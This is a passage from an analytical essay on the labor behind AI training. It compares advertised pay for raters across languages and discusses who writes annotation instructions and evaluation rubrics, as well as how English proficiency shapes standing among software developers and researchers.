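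### What different languages earn

There appears to be no academic or union wage survey that compares raters' pay by language. Advertised rates are the next best evidence, but they come from recruiters and job boards, cover different kinds of tasks, and leave out unpaid time and weeks without work. Errors also appear when ads are copied from site to site. Canada's Job Bank, a government site, relisted the Swedish ad, which was for a remote contract, as an on-site job for an IT analyst in Toronto, and the job site hackajob lists the pay for Odia as up to $22 a year.

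The table lists ads similar enough in wording or type of work to compare. Besides the ads already described, it includes four for scientists with PhD-level expertise, two more for red teaming (Mercor's *AI Red Team Specialist*, for Marathi, and *AI Safety Expert*, for Tamil) and Outlier's *Fluent in Mandarin Chinese?*. All of Mercor's jobs here also require English.

| Platform | Language | Work or qualification | Dollars an hour | Location |
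|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Thai | Degree, completed or in progress | 18–22 | Southeast Asia preferred |
| Mercor | German | Degree, completed or in progress | 48–52 | Western Europe preferred |
| Mercor | Hindi | PhD-level scientist | 23–27 | South Asia preferred |
| Mercor | Russian | PhD-level scientist | 48–52 | Eastern Europe preferred |
| Mercor | Spanish | PhD-level scientist | 58–62 | Western Europe preferred |
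| Mercor | Danish | PhD-level scientist | 61–65 | Western Europe preferred |
| Mercor | Marathi | Red teaming | 20–22 | Worldwide |
| Mercor | Tamil | Red teaming | 20–22 | Worldwide |
| Mercor | Odia | Red teaming | Up to 22 | Remote |
| Mercor | Swedish | Red teaming | 48–62 | Remote |
| Outlier | Mandarin | Ranking and writing | Up to 20 | US, Canada, UK |
| Outlier | English | Ranking and writing | Average 25 | US |
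| Outlier | English | Blind and low-vision testers | Up to 15 | Worldwide |

At the midpoint of each pay range, the ads offer German speakers 2.5 times as much as Thai speakers for nominally the same job. Danish speakers are offered 2.5 times as much as Hindi speakers for work requiring a science PhD, and Swedish speakers 2.6 times as much as Marathi or Tamil speakers for red teaming. The similar gaps across three kinds of work suggest that pay is set by region, but with so few ads the similarity could be chance.

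The regional preference in Mercor's Thai and German ads is explicitly not a requirement. As posted, a Thai speaker in Munich would earn the Thai rate. The pay prediction was that raters' country of residence would matter most. It is partly wrong here, because the rate in these ads depends on the language, wherever the rater lives. This is closer to Bourdieu's line, quoted by Woolard, that a language is worth what its speakers are worth. Similarly, in *Hindi Audio Generalist Evaluator Expert (San Francisco Bay Area)*, Mercor writes that it sets rates for language and audio work "by scope, language, and depth".

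An ordinary account of wages can explain this too. Most people who read Thai live in Thailand, where $20 an hour is good money. If Mercor can fill the job at that price, it has no reason to offer more, and the Thai speaker in Munich can decline. This explanation needs no prestige and no misrecognition, only an employer that pays what it must. It may also explain why the German job stayed up so long. It was still listed after 95 days, when half of the jobs in its category come down within 27, which could mean that German speakers were hard to find even at $50. (Or Mercor may simply keep the ad running.)

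Scarcity explains the pay rates in the table less well. Danish has about six million speakers and Spanish several hundred million, yet work in the two languages pays almost the same. Marathi, Tamil and Odia have less digital text than German or Spanish, which should make good human judgments in them more valuable to a developer, yet work in them is among the worst paid. Scarcity might still matter for Russian. If Mercor excluded people in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus from that job, as it did from the German one, the exclusions themselves would have made eligible Russian-speaking scientists scarce.

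The closest case to a premium for a less common language comes from an earlier set of ads. In 2025, listings on the job site jobRxiv offered bilingual experts in science and mathematics $24.50 to $54 an hour for work in Indonesian or Vietnamese. Mercor's *Bilingual STEM Expert (Spanish and English)* lists $24.50 to $45.50 for similar work in Spanish in the United States. These are advertised ranges, not earnings, and the jobs may have differed in ways the ads leave out. Still, the higher maximum for Indonesian and Vietnamese fits a scarcity explanation, and many such cases with the country held constant would seriously weaken the pay prediction.

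Other ads give the same pay range for several languages. Mercor advertised $35 to $55 an hour for creating science and mathematics problems in any of seven languages, including Arabic, French, Korean and Russian. A listing on Mediabistro, a job site for media workers, offers $15 to $95 for English plus one of seven other languages, including German, Hindi and Indonesian, but that range is wide enough to hide almost any difference between them. So advertised pay doesn't always depend on language, though it seems to in the three groups of ads compared above.

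None of these ads clearly shows a scarce language earning more than English for the same work in the same country. The MacBook job pays $50 to $60 and requires no language besides English, so a German speaker with equally good English gains nothing by comparison, although the tasks differ. At Outlier, Mandarin speakers in the United States can earn at most $20 before bonuses, while the average for English is $25, even though Mandarin is much scarcer there. Credentials could account for some of the difference, because Outlier asks for a degree and writing experience for the English job but lists them only as desirable for the Mandarin one.

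### What the same language earns in different countries

Outlier's pages for Mandarin speakers and for blind and low-vision testers list location among the things that affect a person's rate, along with expertise and the skills assessment. For English, its page for professional writers in the United States gives an average of $25, and its worldwide page for blind and low-vision testers gives a maximum of $15. This gap doesn't show how much location affects pay, because the pages recruit for different work and report different kinds of figures.

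Hindi allows a slightly better comparison. Mercor lists a *Bilingual Language Expert* job that pays people in India $10 to $20 an hour to evaluate AI-generated Hindi, and a *Hindi STEM Translation Specialist* job, listed under New York, that pays $20 an hour to rate translated answers to science questions. The New York rate only matches the top of the Indian range, even though the job also requires scientific knowledge. However, the job is remote, and "New York" may be just a label the job board required.

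Jobs restricted to certain countries can pay much more. Mercor's *AI Evaluation* job, open only to people in the United States, Britain and Canada, pays $47 to $90 an hour for annotating AI behavior and requires no previous annotation experience. Even at the bottom of that range, a new annotator would earn nearly twice as much as a Hindi-speaking scientist with PhD-level expertise, though Mercor wants people with other relevant backgrounds, so the annotator may have expertise of another kind.

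Country should matter most for Spanish, because its speakers live in countries with very different wages. Mercor prefers Western Europe for Spanish-speaking PhD-level scientists and pays about $60, though it could presumably hire them for less in Colombia or Peru. Mercor or its client may therefore want the Spanish of Spain in particular, or may have customers there. Mercor recruits for its *Bilingual Spanish Government/Public Policy Expert* role in both Latin America and Spain, at $20 to $60. That single range doesn't show whether everyone earns the same wage or people in Madrid earn up to three times as much as people in Bogotá.

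### What a credential adds

PhD-level expertise seems to raise Mercor's rates by about a quarter. The midpoint of the pay range is $25 for Hindi-speaking scientists, compared with $20 for Thai speakers who need only have started a degree. It is $63 for Danish-speaking scientists, compared with $50 for German speakers. This estimate assumes that Hindi and Thai speakers would earn the same at the same level of expertise, as would Danish and German speakers, but no ad confirms this.

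If the assumption is roughly right, a doctorate adds about $5 an hour in one region and $13 in the other. This matches Bourdieu's footnote that a qualification's value rises with the value of the person who holds it. The same gap would also appear if a company set local rates and added the same percentage for a PhD everywhere. In either case, the doctorate doesn't make up for the difference in language, since a scientist who evaluates technical answers in Hindi earns half as much as a German-speaking undergraduate.

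For doctors and lawyers, the platform affects pay more than anything in the table. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compiles advertised rates from 3,988 jobs that were open on December 4, 2026 and stated hourly pay. In medicine and nursing, the median rate was $180 at the platform Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. In law, it was $141 at IXO and $20 at RWS. Credentials here have no settled exchange rate of the kind Bourdieu described. A lawyer at RWS could earn a seventh of what a colleague earns at IXO, though the two platforms may hire lawyers for very different work.

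Country explains part of the pay gap between platforms. For law, medicine and finance combined, the best-paying platform advertised 25 times as much as the worst. When AITraining.jobs counted only jobs open to US residents, the gap fell to 12.5 times, from $300 at Surge AI to $24 at Volga Partners. Median pay for English work ranges from $12 at OpenTrain AI to $160 at Alignerr, a bigger spread than between any two languages in the table. "English" covers everything from simple annotation to expert work, and people who explain contract law in English are paid mostly for their legal knowledge.

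### Which explanation fits the pay

Human capital theory can explain why PhDs are paid more. It may also explain some of the pay differences between people doing the same job, because Outlier ties pay to quality, accuracy and time spent. But it could explain why work in German pays 2.5 times as much as work in Thai only if German speakers were far more useful to the developer. Mercor asks both groups for the same qualifications and sets their pay ranges before testing anyone.

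Signaling explains the interest in prestigious universities and in degrees that students haven't finished. It explains little about language, since a Thai and a German with the same degree send much the same signal.

The idea that raters' pay depends on what customers spend is a better explanation. Danes and Germans can afford more AI subscriptions per person than most Thais or Indians, and businesses in their countries can pay more for products that work in their language. But pay would have to follow revenue per speaker, because total revenue can hardly explain why raters earn more for Danish than for Spanish. It isn't obvious why a developer would set pay that way unless it had to match local wages anyway.

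Bourdieu's account fits the overall ranking. The languages of rich countries pay well, whether they are common or rare, and some very widely spoken languages pay badly. In Mercor's more closely matched ads, the rate follows the language even when the rater lives elsewhere. But the ads can't show misrecognition, the distinctive part of his theory, because a recruiter who had never thought about the merits of Thai and knew only what people in Bangkok will accept would post the same rates. For now, local wages and, to a lesser extent, customers' spending explain the pattern more simply. The pay prediction holds in that a language's scarcity adds little to its rate, but this only weakly supports Bourdieu.

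Better evidence would come from people who rate in two languages. If someone rates English answers in the morning and Hindi answers in the afternoon, with the same instructions and measured accuracy, her education and other job options can't explain a difference in her hourly pay. The difference could still reflect what the developer's customers spend in each language, so researchers would also need revenue by language. They could also follow raters who move. A Thai rater who settles in Munich should earn more if pay depends on local wages, at least if platforms have to compete for her, but the same if pay depends on the language.

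Rejected applicants are the most useful people for studying who gets hired. A platform could let a random sample of them rate for a month in their strongest language, on questions with known answers, and compare their accuracy with that of applicants who passed. If the rejected applicants did just as well, and had been kept out by their English, the platform would have mistaken fluency for judgment. Mercor and Outlier may already have most of the payment records needed for the pay comparisons, but this one would require them to hire people they had turned down.

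## Who writes the instructions and rubrics?

OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for InstructGPT's raters and answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues wrote, "We are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study," and added that these stood in for the preferences of OpenAI as a whole. They thought the raters' preferences mattered too, but the raters were paid to follow the researchers' rules.

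While collecting training data, the researchers put helpfulness first when it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness. For the final tests, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rater who followed both sets of rules could therefore have chosen one answer in training and the other in testing without changing her own opinion of either.

Another rule may have taught the model to hedge. The researchers told raters to reward epistemic humility, or readiness to admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the finished model replied that nobody could predict this accurately, listed some of the factors involved, and eventually said the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters following the rule favored hedged answers, and that the reward model learned to favor them too. Such hedging is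 common in academic writing, so the rule may have passed on a professional habit of the people who wrote it. That is a guess, though, and Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how different instructions affect a model.

The researchers tested how much it mattered which raters supplied the data by dividing the raters into five groups and training reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6 percent of the time. If the raters' tastes had differed greatly, the drop would probably have been larger. Shared instructions could explain the small drop, but so could the raters' similar education or the test they had all passed.

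### Three jobs a rater could be doing

Whether researchers ought to write the rules depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' judgment, answering as they think the designers would because the designers have no time to judge every case. They may provide evidence, telling the designers something new about the facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have the authority to settle the question themselves, in which case the designers have reason to respect the decision even if they disagree with it.

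Suppose an AI system writes a joke about mothers-in-law. A company that wants raters to extend its judgment would ask them whether the joke fits company policy. If it wanted evidence of their community's views, it would ask whether most people there would find the joke offensive. If it gave the raters authority to decide, it would ask whether the system should be able to tell the joke.

Coyne argues that each role calls for a different way of choosing raters, checking their work and combining their answers.

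| Role | Whom to choose | How to check their work | How to combine their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers do | Compare with the designers' answers, or with other raters' | Usually one verdict, with disagreement treated as error |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | See whether raters agree with each other | Usually one verdict |
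| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither kind of agreement is a good check | Keep the share on each side |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Neither kind of agreement is a good check | A question of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

If 70 of 100 raters find a joke harmless and 30 find it offensive, a company using raters to extend its own judgment can record "harmless" and treat the 30 as mistaken. If a company studying a community's views did the same, it would lose the disagreement it was trying to measure.

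Coyne classes InstructGPT as a case of extension, and argues that complaints about unrepresentative raters are misplaced in such cases, since people chosen to judge like the designers will tend to resemble them. This is a difficulty for anyone who sees misrecognition in OpenAI's hiring, because a company that openly looks for people who agree with it hasn't mistaken agreement for good judgment in general. It would make that mistake if it later presented the result as what people everywhere want. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch misattribution, and warns that a company could use it to shift responsibility to raters while keeping control. Ouyang and colleagues avoided it by stating whose preferences they had used. Their instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" were less clear. Coyne thinks a rater reading them wouldn't know whether to apply company policy,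 her community's standards or her own.

Anthropic's early RLHF work, also from 2022, is a partial counterexample to the criteria prediction that the power to write criteria is more unequally held than the power to rate. Coyne classes it as a case of evidence because Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreeing with its staff. It chose them mainly for "the sophistication and variation in their dialogues". The raters had more say over the criteria, but only after showing that they could write in a way the company admired. Bourdieu might have said that a company doesn't need to dictate rules to people who already share its taste. A simpler explanation is that a company building a conversational AI wants people who are good at conversation.

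Coyne would leave questions of tone to the company, because there is no correct answer to whether an AI should sound excited or neutral and developers have a property interest in how their products speak. He would prefer representative raters with real authority for political controversies, and he accepts that the extension role risks elitism. But Bourdieu's theory bears most directly on style, so Coyne's division would leave companies in charge of the judgments most relevant to the theory. His argument works well for a single product, but less well if many companies adopt similar styles and people come to see the result as how educated people write, because no company has a property right in that standard.

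### Do the people who follow the rules accept them?

If Bourdieu was right, people with no say in the criteria should still find them obvious. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied how this works among people who label images for computer vision. They spent several weeks at two companies and held 24 interviews, including some with managers in other countries and with engineers who use labeled images. One company, in Buenos Aires, employed young people from very poor neighborhoods, and the other, in Sofia, employed refugees and migrants from the Middle East. They interpreted what they saw using Bourdieu's concept of symbolic power, the authority to impose meanings that other people accept as legitimate and natural.

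A client of the Sofia company wanted every face in a collection of photographs labeled by sex, age and ethnicity, and supplied seven ethnic labels: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". None was specifically for people from the Middle East, where nearly all the annotators came from. Ali, who managed the project, was surprised to be asked how he could tell such things from a picture. "Everything is clear!" he said, zooming in on a face to show how he judged age. He thought nobody had asked him about this project.

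Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, described a project on which she had been certain she understood the instructions until the client told her otherwise. She concluded that she "had been wrong all along". Her reaction resembles that of Bourdieu's peasant, who attributed his exclusion from office to his own lack of ability. Miceli and colleagues found that workers at both companies rarely questioned the labels, and usually took their doubts to a superior instead of discussing them with each other.

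On another project, a prospective client asked Elisabeth's team to count the vehicles at a gas station and invent the categories themselves. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. Several of them worried that they didn't know what the client expected, and the quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most. These workers could see that categories were somebody's choice when they had to choose them. They still preferred the client to do it, partly because clear instructions made it easier to meet short deadlines.

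Miceli and colleagues describe two beliefs that help to keep the labels in place. Workers thought that the labels were self-evident and that whoever was paying had the right to decide. Only the first belief clearly fits the acceptance prediction. A worker who reasons that the client chooses because the client pays has described the arrangement accurately, and need not think the client's categories are natural. The customer explanation predicted this attitude, in which workers treat criteria as a client's order.

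Annotators may also seem to accept a category because they can't discuss it in the company's working language. Many of the annotators in Sofia spoke limited English and gave simplified answers in the interviews, which were in English. When the company's founder briefed annotators in English on another project, Ali translated into Arabic for those who needed it. An intern at the company thought that the staff lacked the vocabulary to explain sensitive categories to refugees, and she had never heard a refugee ask about them. The founder had also proposed whom to interview, which may be another reason for the silence.

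Language can't fully explain the deference, because workers in Buenos Aires also deferred to clients, and they were interviewed in their native Spanish. But these workers earned $1.70 an hour and may have had good reason not to argue. On the other hand, Miceli and colleagues had expected tensions over power to be more prominent among vulnerable workers, so it is less likely that they found acceptance only because they were looking for it.

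Some workers resisted. One theme the researchers identified in their interviews was struggle over the meaning of things, which included moments of subversion by the people doing the labeling. Another was workers' demands for better conditions, which is a different complaint, since a worker can object to her pay and still think the categories are right.

*Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that instructions impose Western social categories on annotators elsewhere, who seldom have a chance to challenge them. The paper relies partly on Miceli and colleagues for this claim, so it doesn't independently confirm their work. Still, it weakens the case for misrecognition, because if workers can't object, a company's records will look the same whether they agree or disagree with the categories.

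Rating text also differs from labeling photographs, because choosing between a warm reply and a brisk one requires an opinion. Text raters may be better educated too, as InstructGPT's mostly were, and might be more likely to think a rule silly even while following it. The 2019 fieldwork therefore gives the acceptance prediction some support for image annotators at that time, and much less for people who judge what language models write.

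### Who writes expert rubrics?

The researchers who ran InstructGPT also wrote its rules, but people outside the company often write rubrics. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers. More than six times as many people wrote criteria for HealthBench as rated answers for InstructGPT.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) reproduces the physicians' criteria for one conversation, in which a woman is in labor at a small rural health post with no surgery unit. An answer earns ten points for advising her to work with the staff to arrange transport by ambulance, local support or private means, and eight for taking into account her region's limited resources. It loses ten for recommending maneuvers that a woman in labor could never perform on herself. Whoever wrote these criteria had thought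 about places without a well-equipped hospital nearby.

All 14 criteria and the woman's question are in English. HealthBench also covers other languages. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, had to replace a criterion about wording that was "unnatural in Portuguese". If the physicians wrote all their criteria in English, a doctor who could judge a Portuguese answer would still have needed good written English to take part.

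The Japanese adaptation of HealthBench shows which parts of a rubric are easy to change. Its makers, who included physicians, replaced American blood-pressure stages with Japanese ones, changed the emergency numbers to 119 and #7119, and substituted Japanese arrangements for an insurer's list of approved providers. But they started from HealthBench's clinical scenarios and its choice of what to evaluate, so Japanese doctors could correct the details of a good answer only after HealthBench's developers had chosen the questions. This resembles Bourdieu's account of a dominant standard by which people judge every other variety of a language. Reusing this material also saved a great deal of work and makes Japanese results easier to compare with results elsewhere.

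Other teams have written their own rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test for Chinese medical models, has 30 yes-or-no criteria for each case. Physicians wrote the clinical criteria using guidelines and local practice. For *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts first agreed on shared standards for recurring requirements, then wrote criteria for each case, with each criterion worth between -10 and 10 points. Three experts worked on every case in turn. *ProfBench* (2025) covers physics, chemistry, consulting and finance. The people who wrote its criteria had a PhD or an MBA, depending on the field, or equivalent experience, and were working in that field.

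The criteria prediction requires writers to come from prestigious universities and English-speaking countries far more often than raters do. *ClinConsensus* counts against it as a general rule, since China has its own medical guidelines and physicians to turn them into criteria. InstructGPT fits it better, because researchers at a San Francisco company wrote rules for a team whose survey respondents were most often Filipino or Bangladeshi. HealthBench could support or contradict the prediction, depending on where its physicians trained and practiced. *JHealthBench-L* describes its criteria as covering diverse countries, but that doesn't establish where the doctors who wrote them come from.

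### Is expertise the real qualification?

People who know medicine should obviously write medical criteria. On this view, authors need expertise, and English is only a tool for writing it down. Human capital theory predicted the same thing, and the professional rubrics support it, since *ProfBench* and *LexRubric* describe their authors by their training and occupation. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for law and finance, shows why fluent English can't replace local knowledge. Its definition of legal accuracy includes identifying the right jurisdiction, and a New York lawyer who writes well may not know Japanese insurance law.

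Experts may also care less about prose than Bourdieu's theory suggests. The physicists and consultants who wrote rubrics for *ProfBench* wrote mostly about their subjects. Only 3 percent of its criteria concern style, mostly formatting and clarity. By contrast, at least four of the ten criteria in the museum rubric that Lambert prints concern how the answer was written.

OpenAI's researchers, however, had the final say on InstructGPT's instructions because they were running the study, not because of their expertise. About 46 percent of the prompts in its comparison data asked the model to generate text, and another 11 percent asked it to brainstorm. The researchers had authority over these tasks regardless of how much they knew about writing stories or advertisements.

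Even in medicine, expertise covers only part of what a rubric contains. *ClinConsensus* has criteria for communication quality and fairness as well as for diagnosis and treatment. A physician knows whether a dose is right, but a patient is a better judge of whether she understood the explanation. In Coyne's terms, we need evidence about facts to judge the dose and evidence about patients to judge the explanation. When physicians write both kinds of criteria, their authority over medicine extends to how people should talk about it, which is close to the delegation Bourdieu described.

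Experts don't always meet each other's standards either. HealthBench includes answers written by physicians, and Dhole and Agichtein had an AI judge grade 300 of them against the physicians' criteria. The answers earned about 37 percent of the available points. The judge was a small model and may have made mistakes, but the criteria may also require a level of completeness that few working doctors would provide in a written reply.

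Some of the criteria seem to conflict. In the labor case, an answer gains seven points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labor progress, but can lose ten for suggesting light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Perhaps different physicians wrote the two criteria, or the criteria refer to different techniques. Requiring a medical degree limits who can write the criteria, but the physicians who write them still have a lot to decide.

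### What a Korean rubric counted

People who write criteria for prose have to decide how much spelling matters compared with originality. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) reanalyzes a study in which three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored six essays by school students and 24 by language models. The rubric had 16 criteria and 100 points. The language models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the school students' averaged 53.44.

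Two formal criteria, spelling and a register suited to the genre, accounted for 44.7 percent of the gap. The language models' essays always received the maximum score for spelling, and 70 of their 72 scores for register were also the maximum. The students did better on creative content and natural Korean phrasing, and slightly better on creative wording. On these three criteria together, they averaged 9.7 points out of 25, about twice the models' average.

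The undergraduates set the scoring weights. They adapted a framework from the National Institute of Korean Language, in which expression is worth 10 of 45 points, and made expression worth 50 of 100. They also added 20 points for creativity, which helped the school students.

Park and Han's figures show that the models would still have led by about 10 points without spelling and register, so the rubric's emphasis on correct form was not the only reason they won. When Park and Han gave content, organization and expression equal weight, the gap grew to nearly 23 points, because the models' essays were also much better organized. The students would have drawn level only if the three criteria on which they did better had supplied about 60 percent of all the points, instead of 25 percent. A different choice of criteria could in principle have reversed the result, but an ordinary school rubric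 is unlikely to give those three so much weight.

The readers agreed least on the qualities that favored the students. One gave all six of GPT-4o's essays no points for natural Korean phrasing, while another gave all six full marks. The rubric set explicit thresholds for spelling, with full marks if errors stayed below 1 percent of the words, but it rated natural phrasing only as appropriate or inappropriate. A developer who wanted consistent grades would be tempted to keep the spelling criterion and drop the one for natural phrasing, even though a native speaker might care more about phrasing. A rubric can therefore come to favor a formal standard without anyone deciding that it is better.

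The study used only two student essays from each of three school levels. The readers had helped write the rubric after seeing which earlier essays came from language models, and they guessed the source of each new essay as they scored it. Their ideas about how machines write may have affected both the criteria and the scores.

### When a language model writes the rubric

For each case, *LexRubric* paid three experts between $44 and $74 each to write a reference answer and a rubric. Developers often avoid this expense by using a language model instead, but the model may leave out what the experts would have included.

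Dhole and Agichtein asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, to write rubrics for HealthBench conversations and compared them with the physicians' rubrics. By the stricter of two tests for a match, the model missed 56 percent of the physicians' criteria, and 56 percent of its own criteria matched nothing the physicians had written. When Dhole and Agichtein first showed it physicians' rubrics from similar conversations, both figures fell to about 41 percent. (By the looser test, only 9 percent of the unaided model's criteria had no match, so these percentages depend heavily on how alike two criteria must be.)

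For the woman in labor, the unaided model's rubric sensibly included urgent transfer to a facility with surgery and a list of danger signs. These would suit almost any emergency, and the rubric left out much of what the physicians had written about her situation, such as working with the staff at the post while she waited. If other models make similar omissions, machine-written rubrics will be weakest where conditions differ most from the usual case, which would matter more to a patient in a remote village than to one in Boston.

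*RubricBench* (2026) found similar weaknesses. The automatic method that came closest to human rubrics recovered only 53.8 percent of their criteria, and it started from general criteria that people had chosen. In one example, where a user had asked for something impossible, the human rubric required the answer to acknowledge this, while the machine-written one checked for particular software libraries.

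It is harder to establish whose standards a model reproduces when it writes the criteria. Coyne discusses a related case, Constitutional AI, in which people choose the principles and a model applies them. He suggests that the model draws on its training text for the meaning of a word such as "harmful", and that this may reflect a community's standards, independent moral thinking or a mixture. A model that also writes the criteria can draw on that text even more. But Chen and colleagues describe methods that take criteria from more specific sources, including court judgments and academic survey papers. Other methods derive criteria from how winning answers in comparisons differ from losing ones. If people made those comparisons, ordinary raters can influence a rubric without writing any of it, which is weak evidence against the criteria prediction.

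Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Alibaba, wanted to improve how the company's Qwen3 models write stories and reports. In *R²-Write*, they used Anthropic's Claude-4.5-Sonnet to produce two rubrics for every creative writing request, one specific to the task and one covering general qualities such as fluency, completeness and creativity. They checked that the rubrics agreed with human judgment, then used them to select training examples and to guide an AI judge. After training, one Qwen3 model's score on a writing test rose from 71.8 to 83.8, though the rubrics were only one part of the method.

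Liu and colleagues designed their method to correct errors that a judge can identify, such as repetition and mistaken citations. They considered aesthetic judgments and cultural preferences unverifiable. But Claude still needed some idea of fluency and creativity to write the general rubrics, and that idea came partly from how Anthropic had trained it. Anthropic's staff therefore probably had some influence on what counted as good writing in an Alibaba experiment, although none of them wrote a criterion for it.

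## How does English affect who gains standing among AI developers and researchers?

OpenAI's researchers wrote InstructGPT's rules because they ran the study. People usually reach that position by building software and publishing papers, and much of that work happens in English. No study appears to have measured whether better English gives anyone more influence over a reward model or a benchmark. The available evidence covers separate steps in a career, and much of it concerns people outside AI.

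| Step | What gets converted | People studied |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documentation and papers | Linguistic capital into saved time | Environmental scientists, students |
| Writing issues and reviewing code | Linguistic capital into social capital | Open-source developers |
| Publishing | Linguistic capital into something like a credential | Environmental scientists, machine-learning authors |
| Being cited | Publications into symbolic capital | Language-technology authors |
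| Being asked to run a project or benchmark | Social and symbolic capital into a delegate's authority | Open-source developers (their impressions only) |
| Being hired | Credentials and contacts into money | Tech workers in global teams |

### Reading, asking and being noticed

Reading in English takes some people far longer than others. In *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities who had published in English. Among those with only one English paper, Bangladeshis, Nepalis and Japanese typically took 91 percent longer than native speakers to read a paper in English, and Bolivians, Spaniards and Ukrainians took 47 percent longer. They estimated that in their own languages they would need less time than native English speakers, so they weren't simply slow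 readers. The extra reading time could be up to 19 working days a year. AI researchers may lose more time because their field produces so many papers, or less because equations and code look the same in every language.

Newcomers to programming have a similar problem. *Barriers and Self-Efficacy* (2023) followed students making their first contributions to open-source software. One student was "confused about my goal" and blamed this on most projects being in English.

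Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, accepts only English on its main site. *From Asking to Answering* (2020) found that the site's users were heavily concentrated in North America and Western Europe, and lists the language policy and unequal internet access among the likely reasons. *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here* (Bhuiyan, Bala Kumar and Staicu, 2026) cites research showing that Stack Overflow's sites in other languages increased participation without harming the English one, so the policy had probably kept some capable people out.

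Bhuiyan and colleagues studied GitHub, where developers share code and discuss changes to it. They collected 9.14 billion messages posted between 2015 and May 2025 and sorted projects by the language of their discussions. The median project with at least 90 percent of its discussion in English had 36 stars, which are a kind of public bookmark. The median was 12 for mixed-language projects and 2 for projects conducted almost entirely in another language. The English projects also attracted more contributors and comments.

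Stars are about as close as software comes to a public count of symbolic capital, since many developers check them before they use or join a project. The gap could arise without anyone underrating work discussed in Korean, because more people can read English and an English project therefore has a larger potential audience, as Woolard's comparison of languages with currencies would suggest. Some projects may also switch to English after becoming popular abroad. Greater attention also came with slower responses, as English projects took a median of 7.2 days to resolve an issue (a bug report or request), against 3.4 days for non-English ones.

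Bhuiyan and colleagues found the phrase "write in English" 3,801 times, and equivalent requests for Chinese 1,334 times and for Japanese 717 times. Speakers of other languages can therefore set the rules on their own projects. One participant, who plainly didn't think of English as the natural language of software, called the use of Chinese a tradition that set the project apart from others that preferred English. The participant said people in some of those other projects had come to feel superior about using English.

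### Who gets heard in a project

The best evidence on how English affects relationships comes from the Apache Software Foundation, which supports more than 350 open-source projects, most of them not about AI. *Perceptions of the State of D&I and D&I Initiative in the ASF* (Guizani, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 624 contributors and accounted for differences such as gender, seniority and education. Contributors who were confident in English had about twice the odds of reporting a solid network of peers. Those who weren't confident had 2.4 times the odds of feeling patronized. Of the confident speakers, 76 percent felt represented in the decision-making group, compared with 56 percent of the others.

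However, English made no significant difference to whether people thought they had an equal chance of getting their contributions accepted. This resembles Bourdieu's distinction between making oneself understood and being listened to. A project may accept a developer's code but not her advice about its direction. But only 8.5 percent of contributors replied, and the survey couldn't include people whose English had kept them from joining. A follow-up, *The State of Diversity and Inclusion in Apache* (2023), found that non-native speakers were increasingly writing documentation and mentoring others. It appeared within months of ChatGPT's release, so AI writing tools can hardly explain the change.

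Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Non-native Speakers' Experiences in Global Software Development Teams*, come closest to testing Bourdieu's account of how one form of capital converts into another. They interviewed 27 Chinese developers and concluded that weak English kept them from gaining social, symbolic and economic capital. But the interviews can't show how equally skilled native speakers would have fared, and the researchers used Bourdieu's categories to analyze them.

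Other studies suggest that a developer's country matters in ways English can't explain. *How Successful Are Open Source Contributions From Countries with Different Levels* (2020) examined 44,000 proposed code changes in 20 popular projects. Developers in Britain and Japan had some of the highest acceptance rates, and those in Ethiopia, Burma and Paraguay had no changes accepted. Amano and colleagues class Japan as a country with low English proficiency and high income, so wealth seems to predict acceptance better than English does here. *On the Relationship Between the Developer's Perceptible Race and Ethnicity* (2021) found that developers perceptible as White also had a higher chance of acceptance.

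*Evaluation Bias and Epistemic Inequality in Global Software Development* (2026) asked engineers in Sweden, the Netherlands, Rwanda and Uganda to rate developers from all four countries. The Europeans consistently rated themselves and each other higher. The East Africans evidently didn't get equal respect, even though English is an official language in Rwanda and Uganda but not in Sweden or the Netherlands. Skill could account for some of the difference, because technical test results varied more in East Africa.

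### Getting published

Among the environmental scientists with one English paper, 38 percent of those from countries with moderate English proficiency and 36 percent of those from countries with low proficiency said a journal had rejected their work because of the writing. The figure for native speakers was 14 percent. About 43 percent of both non-native groups said journals often or always asked them to improve their English during revision, compared with 3 percent of native speakers.

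The scientists also differed in how they got help with their English. Bolivians, Spaniards and Ukrainians tended to ask someone to check it as a favor, while the Japanese tended to pay an editor. Bangladeshis and Nepalis did neither for most of their papers. People who lacked linguistic capital could make up for it with social or economic capital, if they had any. Disadvantages also add up. *Picture an Astronomer* (2025) reports Amano and Dean's finding that women from lower-income countries who aren't native English speakers publish up to 60–70 percent fewer papers in English than native-speaking men from rich countries. All of this evidence comes from sciences outside AI.

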